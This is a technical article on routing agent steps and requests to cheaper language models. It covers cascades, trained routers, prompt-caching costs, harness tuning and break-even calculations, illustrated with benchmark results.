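The diagnosis has the highest quality sensitivity, 1.0, because a wrong one wastes engineers' time. The summary has only 0.4 because an employee will review it. These choices are reasonable, but at the highest cost sensitivity, Topaz also assigns the refund calculation to Mistral Small, which scores 0.506 in mathematics, compared with 0.999 for Gemini. This can happen because Topaz trades quality against cost without requiring a minimum quality for each step.

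All these requirements are estimates from descriptions and public benchmarks. Okamoto and colleagues leave measuring the effect on the agent's final results to future work, so the case study shows how Topaz chooses models but not whether the cheaper ones are good enough.

### Why a step is hard to grade by itself

The quality of a step is hard to measure because it depends on what happens later. Suppose a cheap model summarizes the shop's refund policy but leaves out the $100 limit. The summary looks fine, and the model that processes the refund follows it correctly, but the agent pays out too much. In another run, the cheap model may put a ticket in the wrong category without doing any harm, because the next model reads the customer's original message.

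The developer can change the model for that step alone and grade the final result instead of judging the step directly, but this takes many runs. Suppose an agent has six steps that must all succeed, and five of them each succeed 98% of the time. If a cheaper model lowers the remaining step's success rate from 99% to 95%, the agent's overall rate falls from 89.5% to 85.9%. The developer would need about 1,300 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

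Grading the step alone would take only about 280 runs of each version, because failures elsewhere wouldn't obscure the difference. That works for a step such as calculating a refund, where the correct output is known. For a policy search or a plan, the developer can save the agent's state just before the step, run each model on the step from that state, and have the same strong model finish every run. This removes the variation from earlier steps, although the strong model may repair mistakes that a cheaper one would not.

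## Routing requests to cheaper models

A company that knows the sufficient model for each kind of task still needs a way to get every request to the right one. Routing is deciding which model handles a request, or a step within it, and a router is the program that decides. The five main designs differ in how much information the router has when it chooses:

| Design | Information available |
|---|---|
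| One fixed model | Average results from the eval suite |
| Classification | The text of the request |
| Switch partway | The cheap model's first few steps |
| Cascade | The cheap model's finished work and the result of a check |
| Delegation | Whatever a strong model has found out while working on the task |

More information about a task allows a better choice of model but costs more to get. Reading the request costs almost nothing, while a cascade requires a complete attempt by the cheap model and delegation requires a strong model on every task.

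*AgentRouter* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) traces two of these designs to earlier papers. FrugalGPT, which introduced cascades of language models, tries models from cheapest to most expensive and stops when an answer passes a confidence threshold. RouteLLM, which pioneered trained routers, learns from people's preferences between answers to pick either a weak or a strong model for each request.

### How the cost of a failure sets the trade-off

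Most routers weigh each model's chance of success against its price. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Router*, give the rule for two models. If $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_s$ are the estimated chances that the weak and strong models succeed, and $c_w$ and $c_s$ are their costs, the router uses the weak model when

$$\hat r_w - \lambda c_w > \hat r_s - \lambda c_s$$

The number $\lambda$ converts dollars into probability of success. It equals $1/F$, where $F$ is the cost of a failure. If a model costs $c$ per request and succeeds with probability $p$, its expected total cost is $c + (1-p)F$, and the model that minimizes this cost also maximizes $p - c/F$. A business that loses $10 on every failed request should therefore set $\lambda$ to 0.1 per dollar.

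Take the small and large models from the shop's invented sweep, at $0.01 and $0.20 per attempt. The large model's lead is 1 point on order status, 4 points on refunds and 56 points on disputed charges. The rule picks the small model wherever that lead is less than $0.19\lambda$:

| λ | Cost of a failure | Requests for the small model | Success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | None | 98.6% | $0.200 |
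| 0.1 | $10 | Order status | 97.9% | $0.067 |
| 1 | $1 | Order status and refunds | 96.9% | $0.020 |
| 5 | $0.20 | All | 94.1% | $0.010 |

Varying $\lambda$ traces the router's trade-off curve between cost and quality. With $\lambda = 1$, the shop gives up 1.7 points of success and pays a tenth of what it would with the large model alone. But the rule, like Topaz's, sets no minimum quality, and at $\lambda = 5$ it sends even disputes to the small model. A shop that needs a minimum should exclude the models below it before applying the rule.

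### What the text of a request reveals

In the shop example, the router is given each request's class and each model's performance on that class. A real router has to estimate these, often from the request's text alone. Lei and colleagues at Mercor, which sells evals, recommend using one fixed model when an agent's tasks are about equally hard, and classifying requests only when they show how hard the task will be. Requests often don't show this, as in their login example, and Mercor's own classifiers overfit. Routing mistakes send the cheap model tasks it can't finish and the expensive model tasks that didn't need it.

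*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports a similar failure. Its router chose the right size of model for 78.7% of familiar requests, but always choosing the smallest model would have worked about as well, since that model was enough for 79.3% of the training requests. On the medical questions in MedQA, the router's accuracy fell to 39.2%. It sent 621 hard questions to the smallest model and only once chose a larger model than necessary. An analysis of its decisions found that it relied mostly on the length of the request, and a short medical question can be very hard.

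A router's probabilities can also be accurate on average without helping it choose between models. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a cheap model is right 90% of the time and a strong one 99%. A router that predicts a 90% chance of success for the cheap model on every request is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't identify which requests the cheap model will get wrong. To reach 98% accuracy overall, it has to send 89% of requests to the strong model. If the strong model costs 25 times as much, this saves only about 11% compared with using the strong model for everything.

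Suppose instead that the router could pick out exactly the requests the cheap model fails, and that the strong model solves nine out of ten of those. The router could reach 98% by sending about 9% of requests to the strong model, at an eighth of the cost of using the strong model for everything. The saving therefore depends on how well the router separates easy requests from hard ones, which a calibration score doesn't measure. A company should ask a router's seller what quality it achieves at several shares of cheap-model use.

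### Cascades

A cascade doesn't have to predict whether the cheap model will succeed. It lets the cheap model try, checks the result, and calls the strong model if the check fails. If a share $e$ of tasks goes on to the strong model, the average cost is

$$c_w + e\,c_s$$

plus the cost of the check. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 and solves 70% of tasks, the strong model costs 10 and solves all of them, and the check is free:

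| Check | Sent to the strong model | Average cost | Tasks with an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30% | 4.0 | 0% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers | 24% | 3.4 | 6% |
| Also rejects 20% of correct answers | 38% | 4.8 | 6% |

Always using the strong model would cost 10, so all three versions save money. But a company shouldn't judge a cascade by its bill alone, because a check that misses errors lowers the bill by making fewer calls to the strong model. In the second row, the company saves 0.6 per task but lets through errors on 6% of tasks, so it saves 10 per undetected error. That is worthwhile only if an undetected error costs the company less than 10.

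A perfect classifier would do slightly better than a perfect check, at an average cost of 3.7, because it would avoid failed attempts by the cheap model. The difference is so small that a company with a good check has little reason to predict difficulty in advance. But a good check is hard to get. The shop's eval can compare the database with a known correct result, which a live request doesn't have. Software tasks are easier to check if the code already has tests. A cascade also has to keep the cheap model's work from taking effect until it passes the check, since the shop can't take back a refund. The hardest tasks take longest because two models attempt them in turn.

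### Switching after a few steps

*SWE-Router* looks for evidence of difficulty early in the cheap model's attempt, so that it doesn't have to pay for the whole thing:

1. The cheap model works on a bug report for a few steps.
2. A second model, trained on earlier runs, reads those steps and estimates the chance that the cheap model will eventually fix the bug.
3. If the chance is above a threshold, the cheap model continues. Otherwise, the strong model starts again from the original report.

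The strong model doesn't receive the cheap model's work, because that work can lead it into the same mistakes. The company still pays for the cheap model's abandoned steps.

Son and colleagues argue that two similar bug reports can require very different fixes. One might need a corrected typo and the other a change across several modules. Agents usually spend their first steps finding the relevant code, and the files, failed tests and error messages they find can show which kind of bug it is. They also prove that an ideal router never chooses worse when it can see those steps than when it can't. However, the proof leaves out the cost of the extra steps, and a trained estimator may fall well short of the ideal.

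The method was tested on SWE-bench Verified, with Gemini 3 Pro as the strong model. Of the 500 tasks, Gemini solved 70.4% at $0.78 per task, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 62.4% at about $0.05, and GPT-5 mini solved 55.6% at about $0.03. Using Gemini instead of DeepSeek for every task would therefore save money only if each unsolved task cost more than about $9.

The routing score is the area under a curve of tasks solved against cost, on a scale where the cheap model alone is at 0 on both axes and the strong model alone is at 1. These are the results on the 100 held-out tasks:

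| Information used | GPT-5 mini as the cheap model | DeepSeek V3.2 as the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Request only, best of three standard methods | 0.565 | 0.476 |
| Request only, SWE-Router's estimator | 0.549 | 0.627 |
| First step | 0.702 | 0.768 |
| First two steps | 0.703 | 0.780 |
| First four steps | 0.709 | 0.718 |

The right baseline is probably 0.5, although the paper describes 0 as the level of mixing the two models at random. A straight line between the two endpoints has an area of 0.5, and methods that could barely predict success scored close to that.

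The evidence that seeing even one step helps a lot is weaker than it looks from the table. If Gemini's lead over DeepSeek was proportionally the same on the held-out tasks as on all 500, Gemini solved only eight more of them than DeepSeek did. Solving one more task at every cost level would then raise the score by 0.125, and the largest gain over the request-only version was 0.153. Seeing the early steps also didn't make the estimator better at predicting whether the cheap model would succeed on these tasks. Its accuracy at ranking successful runs above failed ones, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.61 to 0.62 from the request alone and 0.59 to 0.62 with the early steps.

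The test on SWE-smith, a set of bugs added to working code, used repositories that were absent from training. There, the early steps made almost no difference with DeepSeek and lowered the score with GPT-5 mini from 0.626 to between 0.482 and 0.547. The other 400 SWE-bench tasks were in the training data, so the estimator may have learned patterns specific to those repositories. Waiting for a few steps is sensible, but a company should test it on its own tasks before relying on it.

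### Choosing a model at every step

A router can also classify each step as it comes up. In Paul and Nandy's AgentRouter, a small classifier assigns each step to one of four models based on five features: the step's type (such as planning or formatting), how much reasoning it seems to need, the number of tool calls, the required output format, and how full the context window is. To create the training data, Paul and Nandy ran 50,000 steps with all four models and labeled each step with the cheapest model that came within 2% of the best model's quality. When labeling a step, they assumed that cheap models had handled the earlier ones, because a flawed summary at one step can spoil the next.

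They compared it with other routers on 2,400 runs of agents that analyzed documents, wrote code, did research or analyzed data. Quality is relative to using GPT-4o throughout:

| Router | Quality | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, applied to each step | 94.2% | 31.4% |
| Budget-Aware Routing (two models, one choice per step) | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| FrugalGPT, applied to each step | 96.8% | 44.1% |
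| DAAO (one difficulty estimate for the whole task) | 98.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRouter | 97.3% | 71.8% |

Only 14% of the steps needed GPT-4o, which explains how a router could save so much. The other three models were GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3, and all four are now far behind current models. The saving depends on the models' prices and abilities, so it would probably be different today.

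The comparison also favored AgentRouter because it had trained on the same four kinds of work, while RouteLLM had trained on preferences from ordinary chats. When a run's final quality was too low, AgentRouter repeated the failed steps with GPT-4o. In the tests, it used the correct answers to detect those runs, which a live system can't do. These repeats occurred in fewer than 4% of runs but could still account for AgentRouter's half-point lead in quality over FrugalGPT. On agents built with an unfamiliar framework, the classifier's accuracy fell by 6 to 9% and the saving fell to 58%.

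Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TwinRouterBench*, tested routers with newer models on 100 SWE-bench tasks from two Python projects. The router picked a model for every call:

| Router | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Opus 4.6 throughout) | 74 | $54.73 |
| Nearest neighbor | 75 | $55.61 |
| UncommonRoute, hand-written rules | 73 | $172.56 |
| UncommonRoute, trained | 75 | $25.66 |

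The trained router halved the cost with no sign of lower quality. The version with hand-written rules cost three times as much as no routing, perhaps partly because switching models can lose the discount for cached prompts. Commonstack AI makes UncommonRoute and hosts the benchmark's code on its account, so it has an interest in the result, though it did publish the poor result for its own rules.

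Routers can also track a task's progress when choosing a model. The router in *PROGROUTER* (Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, 2026) scores progress from 0 to 1, based on signals such as completed subtasks and whether recent steps helped. It then predicts how much further each model would advance the task. It gives more weight to predicted gains when most of the work remains, and more weight to cost as the budget runs out. Li and colleagues report lower costs than other routers on code, math and question answering.

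### Delegation by a strong model

With delegation, a strong model hands parts of a task to cheaper ones. Lei and colleagues recommend this when tasks vary widely in difficulty and the request doesn't show how hard the task is. One of their examples is an agent that researches possible acquisitions. It might have to summarize a few customer interviews or build a full presentation from a company's internal documents. The strong model plans, makes the judgment calls and reviews the result. Cheaper models explore files, run tests and make routine edits, and this work uses most of the tokens. On simple tasks, the strong model's supervision can cost more than it saves.

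They give no measurements, and *TwinRouterBench* offers two reasons for caution. A strong model isn't automatically a good judge of what a weaker one can do. To find the cheapest sufficient model for each step, Yang and colleagues took a strong model's successful run and replaced its calls with cheaper ones, one step at a time, keeping a replacement if the run still passed. They then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge what each step required. It chose the top tier for only 7 of the 147 SWE-bench steps that needed it, and it underestimated at least one step in every task. The test was harsh, because Opus had to answer without writing out any reasoning and the researchers tried only one prompt.

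The steps that Lei and colleagues would hand off may also be harder than they look. Models from the top two of four tiers were needed for 49% of the steps spent exploring files and 72% of those spent testing and debugging, but for fewer than 1% of simple tool calls. These figures combine several benchmarks, and the simple calls may come from easier tasks. It still seems worth checking with an eval whether a cheap model can explore the company's own code before delegating that work to it.

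### Learned routers against simple baselines

The simplest alternative to a router is to send every request to the model with the highest average score. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this as the baseline in a test with 13 leading models, of which GPT-5 scored highest. The best router, Avengers-Pro, groups similar requests and uses past results to choose a model for each group. It matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, or beat it by about 4% at a higher cost. Several other routers, including FrugalGPT, had trouble saving money without losing accuracy. The commercial router OpenRouter scored 24.7% below GPT-5, although it chose from a different set of models.

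*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) also found modest gains in a separate test with 20 small models. The best single model averaged 68.0, five routers averaged 61.3 to 71.9, and picking the best model for each request in hindsight would have averaged 91.6. Another benchmark, *RouterEval* (2025), found that most existing routers did worse than the best single model in most settings.

More elaborate routers rarely beat simple ones. A nearest-neighbor router finds the past requests most similar to a new one and picks the model that did best on them. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) found that this method, when carefully tuned, matched or beat many routers that were more complex. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *The Routing Plateau*, which tested 21 routers on five benchmarks. The top five, including a nearest-neighbor router, had average scores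 within 0.22 points of each other. Every router scored at least 10 points below what it would have scored by always picking the best model for each request.

Increasing the training data to about 300,000 requests, using a larger text encoder and training that encoder for the task raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are good overall. On requests that few models can answer, the routers still favored the models with the best average accuracy and often missed a model that would have answered correctly. They suggest giving routers part of a model's attempt as well as the request, as *SWE-Router* does.

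Lucky guesses can inflate the score for a perfect choice of model, as in the LLMRank test. To measure this effect, Lu and colleagues ran each model ten times and counted an answer as correct only if most attempts were correct. The score for perfect choice fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so one-off luck is not the main cause of the gap. The test doesn't rule out lucky guesses that a model repeats on every run.

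A router's information seems to matter more than its sophistication. In *Agent-as-a-Router*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose among eight models for 2,919 coding tasks. When Sonnet received only the task description, the average score was 41.4, below the 43.8 from using Claude Opus 4.6 for every task. When Sonnet also received each model's past results by category, the score rose to 47.7. A simple lookup table that used the same results to pick the best model for each category scored 47.5. A company whose eval suite is divided into categories can build such a table from its own results.

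### Requests unlike the training data

Results on familiar requests can hide a serious weakness. Zhou and colleagues trained routers on short coding tasks and then tested them on agentic ones, which require several steps of searching, editing and debugging:

| Way of choosing | Familiar coding tasks | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.8 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 for everything | 43.8 | 57.1 |
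| Nearest neighbor | 47.2 | 14.3 |
| Four small trained classifiers | 46.2 to 47.3 | 8.9 to 21.4 |
| ACRouter | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 57.0 | 75.9 |

The classifiers beat Opus on familiar tasks but did worse than choosing a model at random on agentic tasks. They had probably learned to favor models that write short programs well but fail at longer work. Qwen3.5-Plus, for example, averaged 37.2 on the familiar tasks and 2.7 on the agentic ones.

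ACRouter, the researchers' own system, held up better because it keeps learning. After each task, it runs the generated code and records how well the chosen model did, and it looks up similar past tasks before choosing again. But in a later run, GPT-5.4 alone solved 75.0% of the agentic tasks, well ahead of ACRouter. The comparison isn't quite fair because ACRouter's results predate that run, but it does show how much a company can lose by working on a router while a better single model is available.

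*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) reports a similar pattern on three unfamiliar benchmarks. Two existing routers scored 44.6 and 52.5, the largest model scored 64.5 on its own, and the paper's router scored 66.1. Routers lose less when the new questions are closer to their training data. In *LLM Router* (2026), six routers trained on science and math questions lost between 0.4 and 5.7 points on humanities and social science questions, compared with versions trained on a full mixture. All the questions came from the same multiple-choice benchmark, so only the subject changed, not the format.

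Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, investigated why nearest-neighbor routers fail on new tasks. They removed one benchmark at a time from the training data and used the rest to route the removed benchmark's requests. Most of a request's 100 nearest neighbors came from a single other benchmark with a similar topic or format. That benchmark was rarely the best guide to which model would do well. For example, a question about a legal case may resemble another legal text without requiring the same abilities.

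They measured each choice as its score minus $\lambda$ times its cost, averaged over 13 values of $\lambda$. On two collections of benchmarks, nearest-neighbor routing did no better than the best single model (0.662 for both on the first, and 0.753 against 0.758 on the second). They then replaced the usual similarity measure, which compares the meanings of texts, with one based on a small language model's internal state as it reads the request. This raised the results to 0.701 and 0.773, and most other routers improved too. Nearest-neighbor routing did better at nine of the 13 values of $\lambda$ on the first collection and at all 13 on the second. This may be because the new neighbors more often required the same form of answer as the request.

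The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) notes that few researchers test routers on unfamiliar requests. A company can do so by leaving one class of tasks out of the router's training data and testing the router on that class. It could also send any request unlike the training data to the best single model.

### Adding a new model

A router trained on models' past results has no data on a newly released model. Predicting the new model's results from those of other models works poorly. *IRT-Router* (2025) tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted whether its answers would be good 67% of the time, while an older method was close to random. It may help to give the router written descriptions of the models. In *Router-R1* (2025), the router is a language model that reads a short description of each candidate. Adding two new models improved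 its results without any retraining, whereas other routers gained little or inconsistently.

Running the new model on some eval tasks is more reliable, and it doesn't take many. *LatentRouter* (2026) tested this with models that handle images as well as text. The router's average score was 0.771 with no results for the new model, 0.781 with 16 examples, 0.793 with 128, and 0.801 with all of them, so 128 examples gave about three-quarters of the improvement. In 12 similar tests, *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) found that about 10% of the usual results was generally enough to keep routing competitive. That still required 211 to 2,200 runs of the new model, and then retraining the router.

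*Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (Lai and Ye, 2026) presents RouteFM, a router that can handle new models without being retrained. It is trained on constantly changing groups of anonymous models, each described only by its scores and costs on a few past requests, and learns to infer from these which model suits a new request. A company can then add a model by supplying some of its results. On a benchmark of image and text questions that was not used in training, RouteFM beat the best other router by 2.23 points with eight results per model.

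Eight results may be enough to add a new model to a router, but they aren't enough to tell whether the model should replace the router. To find that out, the company has to run the model on the full eval suite and compare its quality and cost with those of the current router.

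## What the savings amount to once every cost is counted

A router that halves the price of a request may cut a company's total costs by less than half, because the company also pays to build the eval, search for a better harness and deal with any extra failures. The saving can also shrink when an agent changes models mid-task.

### Where an agent's money goes

The harness sends the model the whole history again at every step. If the first prompt has $s$ tokens and each step adds $d$ more, an agent that takes $n$ steps reads a total of

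$$ns + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,d$$

tokens. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more per step, 50 steps come to 2.95 million tokens. A hundred steps come to 10.9 million, nearly four times as many.

Model providers lower this cost with prompt caching. They store the work of processing a text and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *HARNESS PRO*, give GPT-5.5's prices as $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output. This is the bill for the 50-step run if the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step:

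| | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 108,000 | $0.54 | $0.54 |
| Repeated input | 2,842,000 | $14.21 | $1.42 |
| Output | 25,000 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Total | 2,975,000 | $15.50 | $2.71 |

Caching cuts the bill by more than 80%, but repeated input still makes up over half of the remaining cost. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching lowers the price of repeated tokens but not the number the model processes.

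Input also appears to be the largest cost in real runs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In their detailed analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest cost in every phase of the work. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites an estimate from the cost-tracking company Vantage that input makes up about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session.

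Mane also writes that an average agentic coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an average code chat turn. The number comes from Bai and colleagues, but they compared agent tasks with whole conversations about code, each with several turns, so the ratio to a single turn would be higher. The token ratio is a poor guide to cost because most of the agent's tokens are cached input, which is billed at a steep discount. The conversations also came from a separate dataset, so the agents and the chatbots weren't doing the same work.

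Failed runs are another large expense. SWE-Effi, a study cited in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), found that unsuccessful attempts used four times the resources of successful ones on average. At that ratio, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time spends 63% of its budget on failures. Some of the difference must come from hard tasks, which take longer and fail more often. But costs also vary between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, while success stopped rising after the second-cheapest. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

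On tasks that no model solved, GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens than on tasks that every model solved, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. A limit on steps or tokens would therefore save more with some models than with others. Agents' predictions of their own token use were usually too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, so a company can't rely on them and has to measure costs by running its eval.

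### Changing models partway through a task

A cache works for only one model. When a router moves a task to a different model, the new model has to process the entire history at full price.

Suppose the history has reached 100,000 tokens and the router switches from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2, which costs $1.40 per million tokens of new input, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output. Reading the history costs $0.14 the first time and about $0.03 once it is cached. With the same step sizes as before, GLM-5.2 saves about $0.044 per step, so the switch pays for itself after three steps.

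Switching back to GPT-5.5 is more expensive. If its cache has expired, which can happen after five minutes, rereading the history costs at least $0.50 instead of $0.05. The round trip saves money only if GLM-5.2 handles at least 15 steps in between. A router that chooses a model at every step can therefore raise the bill even if it always picks a model that is good enough. Delegating a short, separate job with its own small context to the cheaper model avoids most of this cost.

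Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%*, tested a one-way switch at their firm, Workloft, in which Claude Opus 4.8 would do the hard thinking at the start and then hand the routine work to a cheaper model. They used the logs of 20 real jobs, which had cost $109 in total, to recalculate the cost under different rules, including the effects of caching. Running everything after the handoff on a cheaper model would have saved 43% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 62% with Claude Haiku 4.5. But the saving fell to between 2.5% and 3.6% under their safety rule, which returned the job to Opus whenever the agent opened a new file, hit an error or reasoned at length.

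About 38% of the steps after the handoff met at least one of the experiment's criteria for a hard step, and every job had hard steps late in the run. But the cheap models never attempted those steps, and the criteria may be much too cautious, since Sonnet 5 can presumably open a new file without trouble. The experiment shows that the saving depends almost entirely on how many of the later steps a cheap model can handle, which a company would have to test with an eval.

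Hard requests can also be longer than easy ones, which reduces the saving from routing whole requests. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which the strong model costs 25 times as much per token and handles 2% of requests. If all requests are the same length, routing makes the bill 16.9 times smaller. If the hard 2% use 100 times as many tokens as the others, the bill is only 1.46 times smaller. That is an extreme case, but even with ten times as many tokens, the bill is only 4.9 times smaller. A company should calculate its savings from the share of tokens that goes to each model, not the share of requests.

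Checking a cheap model's work also costs money. If GPT-5.5 reads all 100,000 tokens that the cheap model read, the input alone costs 50 cents. Mane recommends giving the reviewer only the change and the specification. If those come to 3,000 tokens, the input costs 1.5 cents.

### Tuning a harness for cost as well as success

Harness optimization often makes an agent more expensive, because one way to raise the success rate is to add more exploration and checking. RHO, the method that tunes a harness without grades, raised GPT-5.5's success on SWE-Bench Pro from 59% to 80% in tests by Pan, Feng and colleagues, but it also raised the cost per task from $1.88 to $2.68. Their own method, HarnessPro, looks for harnesses that succeed more often and cost less:

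1. **Diagnose.** An AI reads three runs of each current harness on each of ten tasks, and notes both failures and wasted work.
2. **Propose.** A planner writes three plans for each harness, one aimed at cost, one at success and one at a balance of the two. Another AI turns the plans into code.
3. **Test.** The new harnesses attempt a set of validation tasks. A language model has written the tests that grade them, so the method needs no official answers.
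4. **Select.** HarnessPro drops every harness that passes fewer tasks than the original, keeps up to three from the Pareto frontier of success and cost, and starts again.

The three survivors are called lite, medium and heavy. Each is the harness with the lowest value of

$$J = \alpha\, d_{\text{success}}^2 + \beta\, d_{\text{cost}}^2$$

where each $d$ runs from 0 for the best remaining candidate to 1 for the worst. The lite version counts cost double ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$), the heavy version counts success double, and the medium version weights them equally.

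These are the results with GPT-5.5 in Codex on held-out tasks, as success rate, cost per task and average time:

| Harness | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.5%, $0.89, 260 s | 59.0%, $1.88, 337 s |
| RHO | 76.3%, $1.09, 354 s | 80.0%, $2.68, 437 s |
| RHO, repeated and told to cut costs | 76.3%, $0.82, 328 s | 80.0%, $1.90, 375 s |
| HarnessPro lite | 72.9%, $0.43, 230 s | 72.3%, $0.80, 203 s |
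| HarnessPro medium | 76.3%, $0.56, 253 s | 79.0%, $1.26, 326 s |
| HarnessPro heavy | 80.8%, $0.72, 310 s | 80.7%, $1.97, 333 s |

The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for higher success. On Terminal-Bench, the heavy harness beat RHO by fewer than three tasks out of 59, which could easily be luck. But the medium harness matched RHO there at about half the cost. On SWE-Bench Pro, it solved one fewer task than RHO out of 100, at less than half the cost.

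A good part of the saving comes simply from including cost in the instructions. When the researchers told RHO to consider cost and ran it for as many rounds as HarnessPro, its costs fell by 25% on Terminal-Bench and 29% on SWE-Bench Pro, with no drop in success. On SWE-Bench Pro, that version did about as well as the heavy harness for slightly less money. The SWE-Bench Pro scores may be too high for every tuned harness, though, if the agents found official fixes in the repositories' history.

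The tuned harnesses read each task's description and choose a level of reasoning and a budget of tool calls. In one setting, the harness sends the agent reminders to avoid redundant checks after 14 calls and to finish and verify after 26, then blocks further calls after 44. It adds the reminders to the end of the history so that the earlier text stays in the cache. It also shortens long tool outputs. Simply running RHO's harness at low reasoning effort throughout cut the cost on Terminal-Bench to $0.45, but success fell to 62.7%, below the original harness's rate.

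HarnessPro doesn't optimize speed, because response times depend on how busy the provider's servers are. The new harnesses were often faster than RHO's, but not always faster than the original. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild whole programs, the lite harness took 985 seconds per task, compared with 669 for the original.

The cheapest version overall depends on how much a failure costs. On Terminal-Bench, the heavy harness costs $0.29 more per task than the lite one and succeeds 7.9 percentage points more often, so it is cheaper overall if a failure costs more than about $3.70.

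### Nambiar's banking experiment

In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) tuned agents on a banking benchmark. Different models can fail in different ways on the same prompt, so he adapted the instructions to each model. In one configuration, he also routed difficult situations to a larger model. He compared three budget settings by their success on held-out tasks and the total cost of running the models.

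The main result comes from a single benchmark, and the 7% figure excludes developer time. The method also needs a reliable grader to tell successful runs from failed ones, and a company that lacks a grader would have to build one first.

The omitted costs could outweigh the 93% saving. If a request costs $0.32 with the large model, the company saves about $0.30 on it. An hour of a developer's time at $100 costs as much as the saving on about 333 requests.

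### How many tasks it takes to break even

Suppose setting up the cheaper agent takes 50 hours of work at $100 an hour and the search for a better harness costs $1,000, for a total of $6,000. The number of tasks needed to recover that money is

$$N = \frac{\text{setup cost} + \text{search cost}}{\text{saving per task}} = \frac{6{,}000}{0.30} = 20{,}000$$

A company with 500 requests a day reaches 20,000 requests in 40 days. One with 20 a day needs almost three years and will probably have replaced both models by then.

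The search can be a small part of the total cost. HarnessPro's procedure implies up to about 800 agent runs on Terminal-Bench, which would cost around $600 at 75 cents each, plus the cost of the AIs that diagnose and edit. The medium harness saves $0.33 per task compared with the original, so the company would recover the $600 after about 1,800 tasks.

Even a tiny saving per call can be worth pursuing at high volume. Gibson and Elmalaha's *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* describes a small classifier, not an agent, that Airbnb trained to check listings and other content against its policy on transparent pricing. The classifier matched the quality of leading models at about 1% of their cost, and Airbnb calls it thousands of times a minute. At 2,000 calls a minute, saving a hundredth of a cent per call would recover $6,000 in three weeks.

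### A search that lost money

The formula assumes that the search finds something worth using, but *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that didn't. The paper introduces PerfRace, a set of 100 tasks in which an agent has four hours to make a real software project run faster. It adapts the harness evolution method that Wang and colleagues tested on Terminal-Bench, using 40 tasks for the search, 10 for validation and 50 for the final test. GPT-5.6 Luna did all the work, including revising the harness.

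The search cost at least $200 for 24 rounds of revision and $1,176 for validation. These are the results on the test tasks, with three runs each:

| Harness | Average speedup | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.44× | $23.22 |
| Changed by the search | 1.28× | $24.56 |
| Revised between attempts at the same task | 1.54× | $12.98 |
| BOXBOX (revised by the agent during the task) | 1.70× | $16.43 |

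The new harness cost more to run and produced slower software, so no number of tasks would have recovered the $1,376. A check added by the search shows how this can happen. It blocked an agent from submitting code without evidence of a real improvement, but in one test run it looked for the code in the wrong folder and blocked 473 submission requests over nearly four hours.

This was a single search under difficult conditions. Search runs lasted 45 minutes and test runs four hours, so problems that appear later in a run couldn't show up during the search. The validation stage also compared three versions of the new harness with one another but not with the original. Testing the original harness on the same tasks would have added about $390 and might have shown that the company should keep it. It makes sense to include the unchanged harness among the finalists in any search.

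The last two methods in the table have no separate search cost because they revise the harness during the task. In BOXBOX, these revisions took up a median of 13.8% of each run's model cost, yet the whole run cost 29% less than with the original harness. This approach suits a four-hour job, but an agent that handles a refund in ten steps has little time to recover the cost of rewriting its tools.

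### Keeping the eval up to date

Building an eval can be the largest part of the setup cost. Each PerfRace task took an average of 9.1 hours to prepare and used $11.35 in model costs. If a person worked for a quarter of that time at $100 an hour, the labor cost about 20 times as much as the model.

The company then has to rerun the eval when it considers a new model. Tan and colleagues spent $3,683 to test one harness on the 50 test tasks, but most companies' tasks are much shorter. Running the shop's 300 invented tasks once with the large model would cost $60, though comparing several models with repeated runs could cost several hundred dollars. If only a price has changed, the company can recalculate the costs from saved token counts without rerunning the eval.

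Skipping these tests can be expensive too. Fronset's *When LLM Score Bands Overlap, Buy the Cheapest Model in the Group* describes an upgrade of Tencent's Hy3 model that showed no improvement beyond the margin of error on three tasks. The upgrade cost $0.02 to $0.04 per task, while the old version cost at most $0.0021. Fronset is promoting its own benchmark, and overlapping margins don't prove that two models are equally good, but paying at least nine times as much requires some evidence of better work.

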